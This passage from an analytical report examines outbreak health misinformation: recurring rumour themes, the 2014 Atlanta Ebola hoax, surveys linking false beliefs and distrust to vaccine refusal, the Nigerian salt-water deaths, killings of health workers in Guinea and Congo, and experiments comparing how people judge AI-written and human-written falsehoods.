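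Combining the two kinds of record would be better. The alliance was set up partly to do that, with staff in several countries and an AI platform that tracked online conversations. In a May 2026 Reuters report, Ho said the platform was not operating because the alliance couldn't pay the monthly subscriptions. The alliance has staff in three countries, down from five before the United States and other countries cut foreign aid. WHO's regional office said talks on new funding were under way.

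Another WHO project still tracks interactions with communities and has recorded around 500 incidents involving rumours and other false information since it began in 2025. But nobody can later record what people said in a village during the gap.

### Seven themes and where they have appeared before

Nehring and Sittig argue that much the same stories return from one outbreak to the next, even when the disease is different. They list seven recurring themes, and records of earlier outbreaks include rumours close to each of them.

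| Theme | What people claim | An earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Not real | The outbreak is an invention or media hysteria | The hashtag #ebolahoax, 2014 |
| Planned | Powerful people prepared the crisis in advance | "Plandemic" posts about H5N1 bird flu |
| Bioweapon | The virus came from a laboratory as a weapon | HIV as an American weapon, 1980s |
| Hidden cure | A simple remedy exists and authorities conceal it | Nano Silver for Ebola, 2014 (without the concealment) |
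| Drug-company profit | Drug companies exploit the outbreak or caused it | Posts about Ebola plots, some blaming drug companies, 2014 |
| Dangerous vaccines | Vaccines and health authorities are the real threat | "Swine Flu Vaccine will kill you!", 2009 |
| Corrupt response | Delays and confusion prove corruption or a cover-up | Ebola as a business, North Kivu, 2018–2020 |

The bioweapon theme has the best-documented history. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a worldwide campaign claiming that the United States had developed HIV in a laboratory. By the early 1990s people were describing Ebola as a manufactured Western weapon. The 2014 patent rumour is similar, since it suggests that the government invented the virus. During COVID-19, pro-Russian and pro-Chinese sources blamed an American laboratory, according to Science Feedback's *Infectious disease outbreaks*, and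 in 2026 the claim returned in comments about Ebola.

Vaccine rumours have been just as persistent, and they can apparently spread even when there is no vaccine for the disease. The 2009 claims about the swine flu vaccine were followed in 2014 by rumours about lethal injections and a vaccine that worked only on white people. In North Kivu, Red Cross volunteers recorded the claim that the Ebola vaccine kills within five years. Commenters in 2026 again wrote that vaccines were more dangerous than the virus, although no vaccine existed for the strain then circulating, as DW's *How disinformation in Congo is worsening Ebola epidemic* (2026) points out.

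Nehring and Sittig didn't count how often each theme occurs, and their seven themes are broad enough to fit a lot of material. Even on a generous reading, though, only five of Jin and colleagues' ten Ebola rumours fit one of them: the patent, the lethal injections, the white-only vaccine, terrorists spreading the disease, and a plot to cancel the 2016 election. The other five were the zombies, the infectious iPhone, Ebola in hair extensions, a suspected case in Kansas City and airborne transmission. Airborne transmission had the second-highest response ratio of the ten, so a monitoring team that looked only for the seven themes would have missed one of the rumours that people seemed most inclined to believe.

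### What recurrence does for claim matching

The main benefit of knowing which rumours return is time. If a claim appeared in an earlier outbreak, its refutation can be ready before the next one starts, whether people or AI write the new posts. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied 237,677 cascades on X that users had fact-checked. Showing people the users' corrections reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, but the corrections may come too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

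Some of the people who spread the claims also return. In *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours*, Gounder describes many of the accounts posting Ebola falsehoods in May 2026 as repeat players, including one that sells a supplement.

But specific claims vary within a recurring theme. Nehring told DW that there are "100 different variations" of these stories, and a fact-check of one may not apply to another. Evidence that Nano Silver doesn't treat Ebola doesn't refute a Lingala-language video recommending guava leaves, red onion and cloves. Matching by theme would catch both, but it would also catch legitimate complaints, such as that drug companies make money from medicines or that some emergency responses are corrupt.

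Other claims have no earlier version to match. A list drawn up after the last Ebola outbreak would probably not have included the ghost coffin, or the rumour in Ituri province that aid workers were spreading the virus through their vehicles' antennas. Both came from local conversation, where language is also the greatest obstacle. Kasongo told DW that health information has to reach people by word of mouth in other languages besides French and Congo's four national ones. A system that matches new rumours to old ones needs the rumours in those languages as text before it can compare them.

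True material in a false context is even harder to detect. Science Feedback gives the example of posts that cite preparedness exercises and experimental vaccines as proof that someone planned an outbreak. The exercise took place and the vaccine exists, so checking those facts would find no error. The false part is the inference, which the post may leave readers to draw. Real photographs of symptoms can also mislead when someone attributes them to the wrong disease.

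### The Atlanta Ebola hoax of December 2014

The closest precedent for organised deception about an outbreak on social media is a hoax from 13 December 2014, about two months after the American Ebola cases. The main account of it is Adrian Chen's 2015 New York Times Magazine investigation, *The Agency*, which StopFake republished.

Twitter accounts began posting about an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta under the hashtag #EbolaInAtlanta. The hoax included fake news reports and a YouTube video of medical workers in protective suits moving a patient from the airport. The makers had put the airport's logo on a truck, and a recent Beyoncé single played in the background, apparently to show that the footage was new. On the same day, another group of accounts spread a false story that police in Atlanta had shot an unarmed Black woman.

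Chen attributed the hoaxes to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that paid people to post pro-Kremlin material under false identities. The evidence is good but indirect. Many of the Ebola accounts had also taken part in a hoax that September about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant. Most of the fake accounts in the chemical plant hoax had posted through a tool connected to a web domain that a Mikhail Burchik had registered. Leaked documents listed someone of that name as the agency's executive director. Burchik told Chen he didn't work there, but his email address matched the one in the leak.

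Nobody Chen spoke to knew of a department that had run the hoaxes. The presenter of APR's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015), an interview with Chen, said only that the hoaxes "appear to be the work of" a Russian company. Markelov (2025) notes in *Amplifying doubt* that a US grand jury indicted the agency in 2018, but for interfering in American politics.

The staffing figures are for the whole agency. A Russian newspaper reported 400 employees and a monthly budget of at least 20 million rubles (about $400,000). Ludmila Savchuk, who worked there for two and a half months, told Chen that she did two 12-hour shifts in a row and then had two days off. In each pair of shifts she had to produce 15 posts and 150 to 200 comments. Her salary was $777 a month, or roughly 50 to 60 cents per item. This figure is useful for comparison with AI, which can write a comment for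 far less, but it only covers routine comments. No comparable figure exists for the Ebola hoax, which also needed video, props and coordinated accounts.

The Atlanta outbreak hoax doesn't seem to have spread far. Its hashtag trended briefly in Atlanta, and AJC, the city's daily newspaper, wrote six months later that both Atlanta hoaxes were "largely forgotten within days". Chen gives no count of posts or viewers. For the chemical plant hoax, Recorded Future's *#ColumbianChemicals Hoax* counted nearly 5,000 reported events from nearly 1,000 authors, but the chemical company exposed the hoax in a press release about two hours after the first false alert.

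The content analyses of Ebola posts missed the Atlanta hoax because their samples ended in October. Liang and colleagues' collection covers that December and probably includes any hoax posts with more than 10 retweets, but it doesn't label posts by truth or origin. Those labels may be recoverable, because in October 2018 Twitter released over nine million posts from 3,800 accounts affiliated with the agency, according to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*. Researchers could search that archive for the hashtag and count the reposts to measure how far at least one deliberate outbreak falsehood spread when people had to make it by hand.

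## How false health claims changed behaviour and caused harm

Tracing a rumour from user to user shows how far it spread, but not what people did after hearing it. Surveys tell us more about behaviour because they ask people what they believe and how they would act. Reports of individual deaths describe harm directly, but often leave some doubt about the cause. Experiments can establish cause, but most have measured intentions rather than actions.

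### Belief and refusal in North Kivu

Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo in North Kivu in the first half of September 2018, about a month after officials declared the Ebola outbreak. Of these adults, 25.5% believed that Ebola was not real. Larger shares believed that someone had fabricated the outbreak to make money or to destabilise the region. In all, 45.9% believed at least one of the false statements in the survey, and 18.2% believed all of them.

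Lack of information doesn't seem to explain this, since every respondent had heard of the outbreak and most had received information about symptoms, protection and where to seek care. Much of that information came through informal channels. Friends and family had told 88.8% of respondents about Ebola, and religious leaders had told 73.1%, compared with 52.8% for health professionals and 28.7% for the national government.

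Only 31.9% of respondents trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and even fewer trusted the provincial and national governments. Respondents who believed any of the false statements had less trust in the government and health professionals, and were less likely to accept an Ebola vaccine or seek formal medical care.

That last difference is large, with odds ratios of 0.22 for accepting the vaccine and 0.06 for seeking formal care. These ratios apparently compare people who believed the false statements with people who didn't. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 75% of non-believers would accept the vaccine, their odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying by 0.22 gives 0.66 to 1, so about 40% of believers would accept it. A second pair of odds ratios, 1.40 and 1.16, presumably shows that both behaviours become more likely as trust rises.

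These are stated intentions, which vary considerably between surveys. In Beni and Butembo, 63.3% said they would accept the vaccine, while *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, which covered more of the province, found 85%. Beliefs are also hard to compare across outbreaks. Gichuki, in *The second epidemic*, cites an ActionAid finding that one in three people at the epicentre of the 2026 outbreak did not believe Ebola was real. That is higher than the earlier 25.5%, but the figures come from different surveys in different places, so the difference can't be attributed to AI or any other change since 2018.

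### Distrust as a common cause

*On the coloniality of global public health* criticises reading the North Kivu survey as evidence that people refused the vaccine because they thought Ebola was a hoax. Its author saw journalists, scholars, Congolese officials and WHO come to claim that this belief caused the refusals, and argues that the claim contributed to blaming people with Ebola for the spread of the disease.

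The survey can't support such a strong claim, because distrust of the government may be a confounder, a shared cause of both the belief and the refusal.

A confounder can produce a large association on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 people trust the authorities and 500 don't. Among those who trust them, 20% believe that Ebola is a hoax and 80% would take the vaccine. Among those who don't, 70% believe the hoax and 40% would take the vaccine. Within each group, believers and non-believers are equally likely to take it. In total, 220 of the 450 believers (49%) would take the vaccine, compared with 380 of the 550 non-believers (69%). The odds ratio for taking the vaccine is 0.43, even though believing the hoax changed nobody's decision.

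*Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?* used data from Liberia during the West African Ebola epidemic and found that trust in the government was the most important predictor of who was misinformed. In interviews reported in *Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response to Ebola*, Liberians described suspicions that officials were profiting from Ebola and that the chlorine used in treatment units was poison. This distrust kept people away from the units. One respondent from Lofa County said that people were more willing to listen to someone they knew, and that some were alive because of it.

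The reasons people in North Kivu gave for refusing the Ebola vaccine also fit this explanation. Of those who would not accept it, 71.5% said it was unsafe and only 12.0% said it was not needed. If disbelief in Ebola had been the main obstacle, more people would presumably have said they didn't need a vaccine. They also did not object to vaccines in general, which 88.5% of all respondents considered safe. They doubted this particular vaccine, and perhaps the people offering it.

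Researchers can adjust for trust statistically, but a few survey questions measure it only roughly. Adjustment can also hide real harm. If a rumour makes someone distrust health workers, and that distrust leads them to refuse treatment, comparing only people with equal trust leaves out part of the damage the rumour did. People could also decide to refuse first and then adopt a belief that justifies it. A single survey can't separate these possibilities. But if distrust explains most of the refusal, many new AI-made falsehoods would change behaviour much less than an odds ratio of 0.22 suggests.

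### The salt-water deaths in Nigeria

Some harm is easier to connect to a specific claim. In early August 2014, a Nigerian student sent a text message as a joke, saying that Ebola was spreading through the air. It told people to bathe in hot salt water before daybreak and drink as much salt water as possible. In *Nigerian Ebola Hoax Results in Two Deaths* (Neporent, 2014), a development consultant in Nigeria said that everyone he knew had received the message several times within hours. Friends and relatives apparently woke each other in the early morning to follow the advice.

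On 8 August, the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard* reported that two people had died and 20 more were in hospital after drinking too much salt water. Both of the dead reportedly had high blood pressure, which makes a large dose of salt more dangerous. WHO also attributed two deaths to the salt-water rumour, according to BioPharma Dive, a trade news site. *Media coverage of the Ebola virus disease* points out that Ebola itself had killed the same number of people in Nigeria by then.

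The link between claim and harm is unusually direct because the message told people to drink salt water, and drinking it injured them. Even someone who trusted the authorities might have drunk it because they took Ebola seriously and wanted protection.

The number of posts gave little indication of the danger. Symplur, a company that tracks health topics on Twitter, found that posts with the words "Ebola", "salt water" and "drinking" began on 4 August and peaked at only about 450 on 8 August. Fung and colleagues' Twitter sample began on the same day, but it was worldwide, so a dangerous rumour in one country would barely have changed the share of posts containing misinformation. The sample also did not include text messages between relatives.

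The number of people who believe a claim isn't a reliable measure of its danger either. *Misconceptions and Rumors about Ebola Virus Disease in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a systematic review, cites a survey in which 41% of participants in Sierra Leone believed that bathing in salt and hot water could prevent Ebola. A salt bath is mostly harmless, although someone who relies on it may neglect real precautions. The Nigerian message was more dangerous because it also told people to drink the salt water.

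The rumour faded quickly after the government campaigned against it on traditional and social media, and by 10 August almost no Twitter posts mentioned the treatment. According to an apology that thousands of Nigerians reposted, the student tried unsuccessfully to explain that she had started the rumour as a joke, and even her mother called her to pass on the warning.

### The Womey killings in Guinea

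Other rumours led people to harm someone else. On 16 September 2014, a team of officials and journalists arrived in Womey, a village in southeastern Guinea, to teach people how to avoid Ebola. AP's *Guinea* (2014) reports that residents attacked them with knives and rocks and killed eight people. CPJ's *Journalists killed while covering Ebola education campaign in Guinea* (2014) reports that the dead included a radio journalist and two community radio workers, whose bodies lay with the others in a septic tank. According to a press digest from the health policy organisation KFF, a government spokesman said the attackers had claimed that the team came to spread Ebola.

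Less than three weeks before the accusation, workers had sprayed disinfectant through a busy market in the nearby city of Nzérékoré. The spraying set off attacks on the Ebola hospital and on health workers, and 22 people were wounded, according to *Historical Parallels, Ebola Virus Disease and Cholera*. The team in Womey was there to disinfect as well as teach, so villagers who had heard about the market could easily have taken the visit for a repeat of the spraying.

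Wilkinson and Fairhead (2017), in *Comparison of social resistance to Ebola response in Sierra Leone and Guinea*, argue that politics explains such violence better than culture does. Open resistance was rarer in Sierra Leone than in Guinea. The state in Sierra Leone ran its response through different structures, which had a different relationship to the institutions people trusted. False beliefs about Ebola were common in both countries, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

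In two later incidents in the Forécariah region of Guinea, people drew false conclusions from things they had seen. In January 2015, senior police gave medication to a healer in the village of Laya, and he promptly died. Villagers accused the police of killing him and spreading Ebola, and lynched two people. In nearby Sinkine, people noticed that health officials had killed frogs while cleaning a water source, and concluded that the officials had come to kill them too. Wilkinson and Fairhead note that Ebola messages had made people more alert to dead animals. Accurate health information and a real observation had therefore contributed to a false belief.

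Violence of this kind was not typical. *The 2021 Ebola virus outbreak in Guinea* describes resistance as the exception and says that most people cooperated with the response. It also reports that the military retaliated against the people of Womey, which is unlikely to have improved trust.

The killings are only the most visible harm. *Historical Parallels, Ebola Virus Disease and Cholera* argues that distrust and violence led people to hide cases, bury the dead unsafely and refuse to name their contacts, which helped the virus spread. The resulting infections may have killed far more people than the attacks did. But it would be very hard to estimate how many of these infections any particular rumour caused, because fear, conflict and harsh treatment by the authorities had similar effects.

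### From village talk to killings in Tshopo

The rumour about shrinking genitals in Tshopo in 2025 is a better case for studying how online posts can add to danger on the ground. Reuters examined more than a dozen video testimonials and spoke to at least 20 people, including local officials and health workers. Its investigation dates several of the steps:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | The rumour is already moving through villages when WHO's alliance hears of it |
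| 3 October | A church in Kisangani, the provincial capital, posts a video of a pastor claiming a miracle cure |
| 6 October | Health workers reach villages in the Isangi area, and crowds kill four of them |
| 7 October | The governor's office declares the rumour false and dangerous |

The health workers had come to conduct vaccination surveys unrelated to the supposed illness. In the village of Ilambi, young men saw strangers with high-visibility vests and tablet computers and accused them of secretly spreading the illness. Two doctors on the team tried to explain their research, and the attackers killed them on the spot. Two colleagues in nearby Yafira asked a policeman for help, but a crowd killed them too. Four officials and a survivor confirmed the killings, though Reuters could not independently verify every event around them.

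The videos that Reuters describes showed real people. In one, a taxi driver stood on a stage at a Christian gathering and said that a pastor had cured him through prayer. The pastor's TikTok channel has more than 400,000 subscribers. Reuters verified two of the videos, and a university student who appears in one told the agency that he had seen other people cured. Reuters gives no indication that AI produced the Tshopo videos, although Africa's Centres for Disease Control and Prevention blames cheap AI, along with social media, for worsening mistrust of medicine in Africa. The videos apparently didn't need AI to be convincing, because they showed pastors and witnesses speaking before their own congregations.

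As Reuters describes them, the videos promised a cure and didn't accuse health workers of anything. A moderator looking for calls to violence would probably have let them through. They could still have contributed to the killings by persuading people that the illness was real, since people who thought it was imaginary would have had no reason to attack a stranger for spreading it.

The link between the videos and the attackers is the weakest part of the evidence. Reuters does not establish whether the men in Ilambi had watched any of the videos, and the earliest dated one appeared only three days before the attack. The rumour was already spreading by word of mouth, so the killings might have happened without social media, and there is no way to test how much difference the videos made.

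The violence later spread to other parts of Congo. The alliance counts at least 17 reported killings linked to the rumour, including the four health workers, though Reuters could not verify the other deaths. Local officials investigated five alleged victims of the illness and found no evidence that it was real. The accusation against health workers reappeared in October 2026 with a different disease. Radio Okapi's *Un infirmier tué à Bafwasende sur fond de rumeurs liées à Ebola* (2026) reports that young people in another part of Tshopo killed a nurse whom they accused of contaminating water sources with Ebola.

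### Experiments with COVID-19 vaccine claims

An experiment can isolate the effect of a false claim, which a survey or a news investigation can't. If researchers randomly choose who sees the claim, distrustful people should be about equally common in the group that sees it and the group that doesn't, so distrust can't explain a difference between them.

Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, ran a trial in the United Kingdom and the United States in September 2020, before either country had a vaccine. They showed some people recent misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and others factual information. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the misinformation lowered the intention to vaccinate by 6.2 percentage points in the United Kingdom and 6.4 in the United States, relative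 to the factual information. The declines were larger for misinformation that sounded scientific.

This is good evidence that false claims can change what people say they will do, but it doesn't show that 6% fewer people went on to get vaccinated. Participants answered a question about a vaccine that didn't exist yet, soon after seeing several false posts, and some may have changed their minds later. Part of the difference could also come from the factual information, if it made people more willing to get vaccinated.

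Other experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes both the decline in Loomba and colleagues' trial and the average effect across experiments as small. In one experiment, false information about COVID-19 slightly reduced intentions to vaccinate but had no effect on other intentions. The statement also cites a study in which the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users shared in a US county predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. This is stronger evidence than a single survey because the sharing came before the changes, but people in a county may share false posts and become hesitant for the same reason.

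A small average effect could still matter a great deal if enough people see the claim. To estimate how much, researchers need to measure persuasion and exposure together.

### Misleading news and flagged falsehoods on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied the impact of stories about COVID-19 vaccines in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They defined a story's impact as the combination of how persuasive it is and how many people see it, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

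The study began with two experiments, described in VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and afterwards how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Seeing a single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second experiment tested 90 widely shared vaccine articles on another 10,122 Americans.

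A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as surprise, plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. False headlines tended to be more damaging, but falsehood had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the suggestion of harm. Whether a headline came from a mainstream outlet or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

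The team then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion total views.

A rough calculation shows why the flagged links had so little effect. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so the average user saw a flagged link 0.037 times:

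8.7 million views ÷ 233 million users ≈ 0.037 views per user

0.037 × 1.5 percentage points ≈ 0.06 percentage points

The researchers' own estimate, which predicted the effect of each link separately, was a reduction of 0.05 points per user. For stories that cast doubt on the vaccine but had not been flagged by fact-checkers, the estimated reduction was 2.28 points according to CIDRAP's *Study*, or about 46 times as much. These stories were less persuasive per view, but people saw them hundreds of millions of times.

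The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but many people who saw the headline would not have opened the article. Mainstream outlets seem to have contributed so much because their audiences are large, since the experiment found no sign that their names made a headline more persuasive.

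The researchers estimate that without this sceptical content, about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated. A change of 2.3 points among 233 million users would be about 5.4 million people, so the estimate presumably allows for some people not acting on their intentions. It is a prediction from headline experiments rather than a count of observed decisions, and it assumes that the small effects of many separate views add up. On the other hand, the data covered only links, so they left out the effect of videos, photos and text posts uploaded directly to Facebook.

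Flagged links may have had few views in early 2021 partly because Facebook deliberately showed them to fewer people, so the 46-fold difference doesn't show that outright falsehoods would have had few views without that intervention. Facebook has since wound down the fact-checking programmes that helped it find false claims, as Reuters notes, so the same calculation today could give a quite different ratio.

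### Why a count of false posts is a poor guide to harm

A count of false posts would probably not include the *Chicago Tribune* story. Under Chew and Eysenbach's coding rules for H1N1, a post that linked to it would have been a "resource", the category for news, and so could not be labelled misinformation. Sell and colleagues' "half-true" category might have included a post that misrepresented the story, but not necessarily one that just repeated the headline. If AI systems produced thousands of accurate but alarming headlines about a new vaccine, a content analysis could show no rise in falsehoods even as more people refused the vaccine.

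Comparing outbreaks by their share of false posts is also misleading. The share was about four times as high in Sell and colleagues' American sample from October 2014 as in Fung and colleagues' Twitter sample from August, but the salt-water deaths in Nigeria happened in August. Even if the samples had been perfectly matched, a joke about zombies that someone took seriously and an instruction to drink salt water would each have counted as one false post.

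A false claim can lead to killings even when few people believe it. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* reports that only 2% of respondents in North Kivu named health workers when asked how Ebola spreads. A public health campaign that ranked false beliefs by how common they were would put this one near the bottom, although it is similar to the accusation that led to the killings in Womey. A small crowd that believes visitors are poisoning the village may be enough to cause violence, whereas a vaccine rumour usually has to persuade many people before it affects the course of an epidemic.

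Posts can also increase because harm has already happened. The Nigerian posts peaked on the day *Vanguard* reported the deaths, and Symplur's search terms would have matched warnings as well as the original advice. In Tshopo, WHO's *Infodemic Insights report* (2025) recorded a spike in conversations about the genital rumour in the first half of October, but these included comments on the marches and a strike that followed the violence. An analyst who saw only the total might conclude that a surge of false posts had caused the killings, when some of the posts were reactions to them.

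## Experiments comparing AI-written and human-written health falsehoods

The trials that measured how false claims affect vaccination intentions used claims written by people. Applying their results to AI-written claims requires knowing whether readers respond to those claims differently. Since 2023 several teams have compared AI-written and human-written falsehoods, mostly using short texts about COVID-19 or politics.

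### GPT-3 against real Twitter posts

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) is an early comparison that many later studies cite. The researchers chose 11 topics that attract false claims, including vaccine safety, masks and COVID-19, but also climate change and the flat Earth. They collected accurate and false posts by real Twitter users on these topics, then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write its own posts of both kinds. This gave 220 posts, 55 in each of the four groups. In an online quiz, 697 people, most of them from English-speaking countries, judged whether posts were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them.

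| | Human-written posts | GPT-3 posts |
|---|---|---|
| False posts recognised as false | 92% | 89% |
| Accurate posts recognised as accurate | 72% | 84% |

People mistook GPT-3's false posts for accurate ones 11% of the time, and human-written ones 8% of the time. The difference is three percentage points, or an increase of more than a third, but people recognised most of the false posts from both sources. GPT-3's advantage over human writers was four times as large for accurate posts, so it would have helped a health agency more than someone spreading falsehoods. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text was easier to understand. People also judged its posts faster, in about 20 seconds each, compared with 26 for human posts.

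People taking the quiz had to look for falsehoods, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through a feed. The human and GPT-3 posts also covered the same topics but didn't necessarily make the same claims. If GPT-3's false claims happened to be more plausible, its small advantage would come from the claims rather than their wording.

### Later results on belief and sharing

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, found the opposite. They took ten false COVID-19 claims from fact-checking sites and an earlier study, and had GPT-4 write ten more. The 988 American participants, who didn't know that all 20 claims were false, rated the human-written claims as accurate 49.6% of the time and the GPT-4 claims 36.3%.

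Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the type of text may explain the contradiction, because real Twitter posts can contain grammatical mistakes that give them away and news-style claims usually don't. How the claims were selected may matter more. A claim like "The second booster has 8 strains of HIV" had presumably spread far enough for fact-checkers to notice it, so the human set was largely made up of successful rumours. The GPT-4 set was whatever the model wrote when given a one-sentence request, and some of its claims were rather bland, such as that the coronavirus spreads only in cold weather or low humidity. Some participants had probably also seen the human claims during the pandemic.

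Despite the difference in belief, participants were about equally willing to share the two kinds of claim (11.6% for human-written claims and 11.9% for GPT-4 claims). Belief and willingness to share were only weakly correlated (0.16), so an experiment that measures belief alone may predict sharing poorly.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), found almost no difference on either measure. Its 27,000 participants, from 27 European countries, saw eight headlines about the war in Ukraine. AI-written headlines averaged 2.40 on a four-point scale of how real they seemed, and human-written ones averaged 2.34. The gap between real and fake headlines was 0.45, more than seven times as large. The averages are precise because there were so many participants, but eight headlines are a small sample of what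 people or AI models could write, and none were about health.

Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, reviewed 15 studies published between January 2023 and August 2025. They conclude that generative AI substantially increases the volume, speed and perceived credibility of health disinformation. The direct comparisons of belief only weakly support the claim about credibility, since one found that people believed AI-written falsehoods slightly more, another found a larger difference in favour of human-written ones, and a third found hardly any difference. The review also found that people's intention to share a claim is only loosely related to how accurate they think it is, which matches the COVID-19 experiment.

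Some researchers have studied who is likely to believe AI-written falsehoods, without comparing them to human-written ones. In Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues' *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), 99 Polish university students each read one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. On average, students rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue 5.3 out of 7, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.7 and the strongly pseudoscientific one 3.4. Students with more intellectual humility, meaning awareness that their own beliefs could be wrong, found the two false dialogues less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46). The correlation was close to zero for the accurate dialogue.

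Rządeczka and colleagues interpret this as a filter that works selectively against false content. That may be right, but only 33 students read each dialogue, and the 95% confidence intervals for the accurate dialogue (−0.38 to 0.31) and the strongly pseudoscientific one (−0.69 to −0.14) overlap considerably. The study also had no human-written dialogues, so it can't show whether humility protects people better or worse against AI-written falsehoods than against human-written ones.

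### Recognising AI authorship

People are bad at telling whether an AI wrote a short text. Participants in the GPT-3 quiz were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They recognised 63% of human posts as human but only 37% of GPT-3 posts as AI-made, because they tended to label everything human. Taking the quiz also lowered their confidence in their ability to spot AI text, from an average of about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, even before they saw their scores.

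In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested whether people could tell if advice about diabetes and back pain was written by AI or a human. They found little evidence that participants could, and neither brief training nor living with the condition made a difference. Many participants relied on features of the text that were unreliable signs of authorship. These results are discouraging for plans to have patient forums police AI content themselves.

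Recognising AI authorship may also matter less than it seems, because people can apparently judge a claim reasonably well while being wrong about who wrote it. About 62% of the Polish students correctly said that their dialogue involved an AI. Students with more humility were better at doubting the false dialogues, but no better at recognising the AI's involvement.

### What the human-written texts were

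These experiments differ in how much they can say about outbreak rumours, because only two of them used any.

| Study | Human-written texts | Real outbreak rumours? |
|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | Twitter posts on 11 topics | Some, about COVID-19 |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | False claims, mostly from fact-checkers and an earlier study | Yes, about COVID-19 |
| Stefkovics and Gere | Headlines about the war in Ukraine | No |
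| Shulman and colleagues | Advice on diabetes and back pain | No |
| Rządeczka and colleagues | None | No |

None of these experiments used rumours from the H1N1 or Ebola archives. In a better test, researchers would take an old rumour in its original wording, have a model rewrite it, and randomly choose which version each person reads. Any difference in belief would then come from the writing, since the claim would be the same. Researchers would have to leave out rumours as dangerous as the advice to drink salt water, or at least tell participants immediately afterwards that the claim was false.

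### Changing the apparent speaker

Testing source credibility requires the reverse design, which keeps the text the same and changes only the apparent author. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) did this with a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, written mostly by ChatGPT. Some readers saw the article attributed to a human author, "Alex Kennedy", and others to ChatGPT. Both versions influenced readers' reasoning, with no significant difference between them.

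The team also tested whether warnings about AI would reduce the article's influence. Explaining why AI text can be biased or false lowered readers' general trust in AI, but didn't significantly reduce this article's influence. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect either. Correcting the article's content reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the advance warning removed that influence entirely. For outbreak rumours, this is an argument for putting effort into refuting claims, whoever wrote them.

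An unknown name carries little authority, so these results don't show what would happen if the false article were attributed to a doctor. The team avoided health topics because of the potential for direct harm, and the same concern probably makes it hard to get approval for experiments with fake doctors.

Studies of AI labels have had mixed results. According to Stefkovics and Gere, some found that people rate a headline as less accurate when it carries an AI label, even if the headline is true or a person wrote it. Others found that labels made little difference to belief or persuasion. In one study they cite, corrections were more persuasive when they seemed to come from a human expert than from an AI. If that holds for outbreaks, a label could make a ministry's honest AI-drafted leaflet less persuasive, while people spreading falsehoods would leave the label off.

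Faces and voices may have a larger effect than names. *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (2025) compared false text about cancer prevention with deepfakes, which are AI-manipulated audio or video. The deepfakes increased misperceptions more than the text did, and they discouraged fact-checking among people for whom the topic was especially relevant. But a video differs from a text in many ways besides showing a speaker, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the face. This matters because Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) describes deepfakes of real academics already being used to sell supplements.

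*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment in which listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time. In another experiment, older-looking AI doctor avatars got higher trust ratings. Both results suggest that a fake doctor could be convincing, but neither experiment measured whether people believed a false medical claim.

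There is even less evidence on style. The same paper hypothesises that clinical terms make people believe a false claim more and make them more likely to act on it, but leaves this for others to test. Loomba and colleagues' vaccine trial gives the idea some support, since scientific-sounding misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more. In the Polish study, however, students found the strongly pseudoscientific dialogue, which claimed that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways, no more credible than the milder one. Neither study changed only the vocabulary while keeping the claim the same. None of these experiments isolated the effect of invented references or an official-looking format, so any figure for those effects in an estimate of harm would be a guess.

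### AI against expert persuaders

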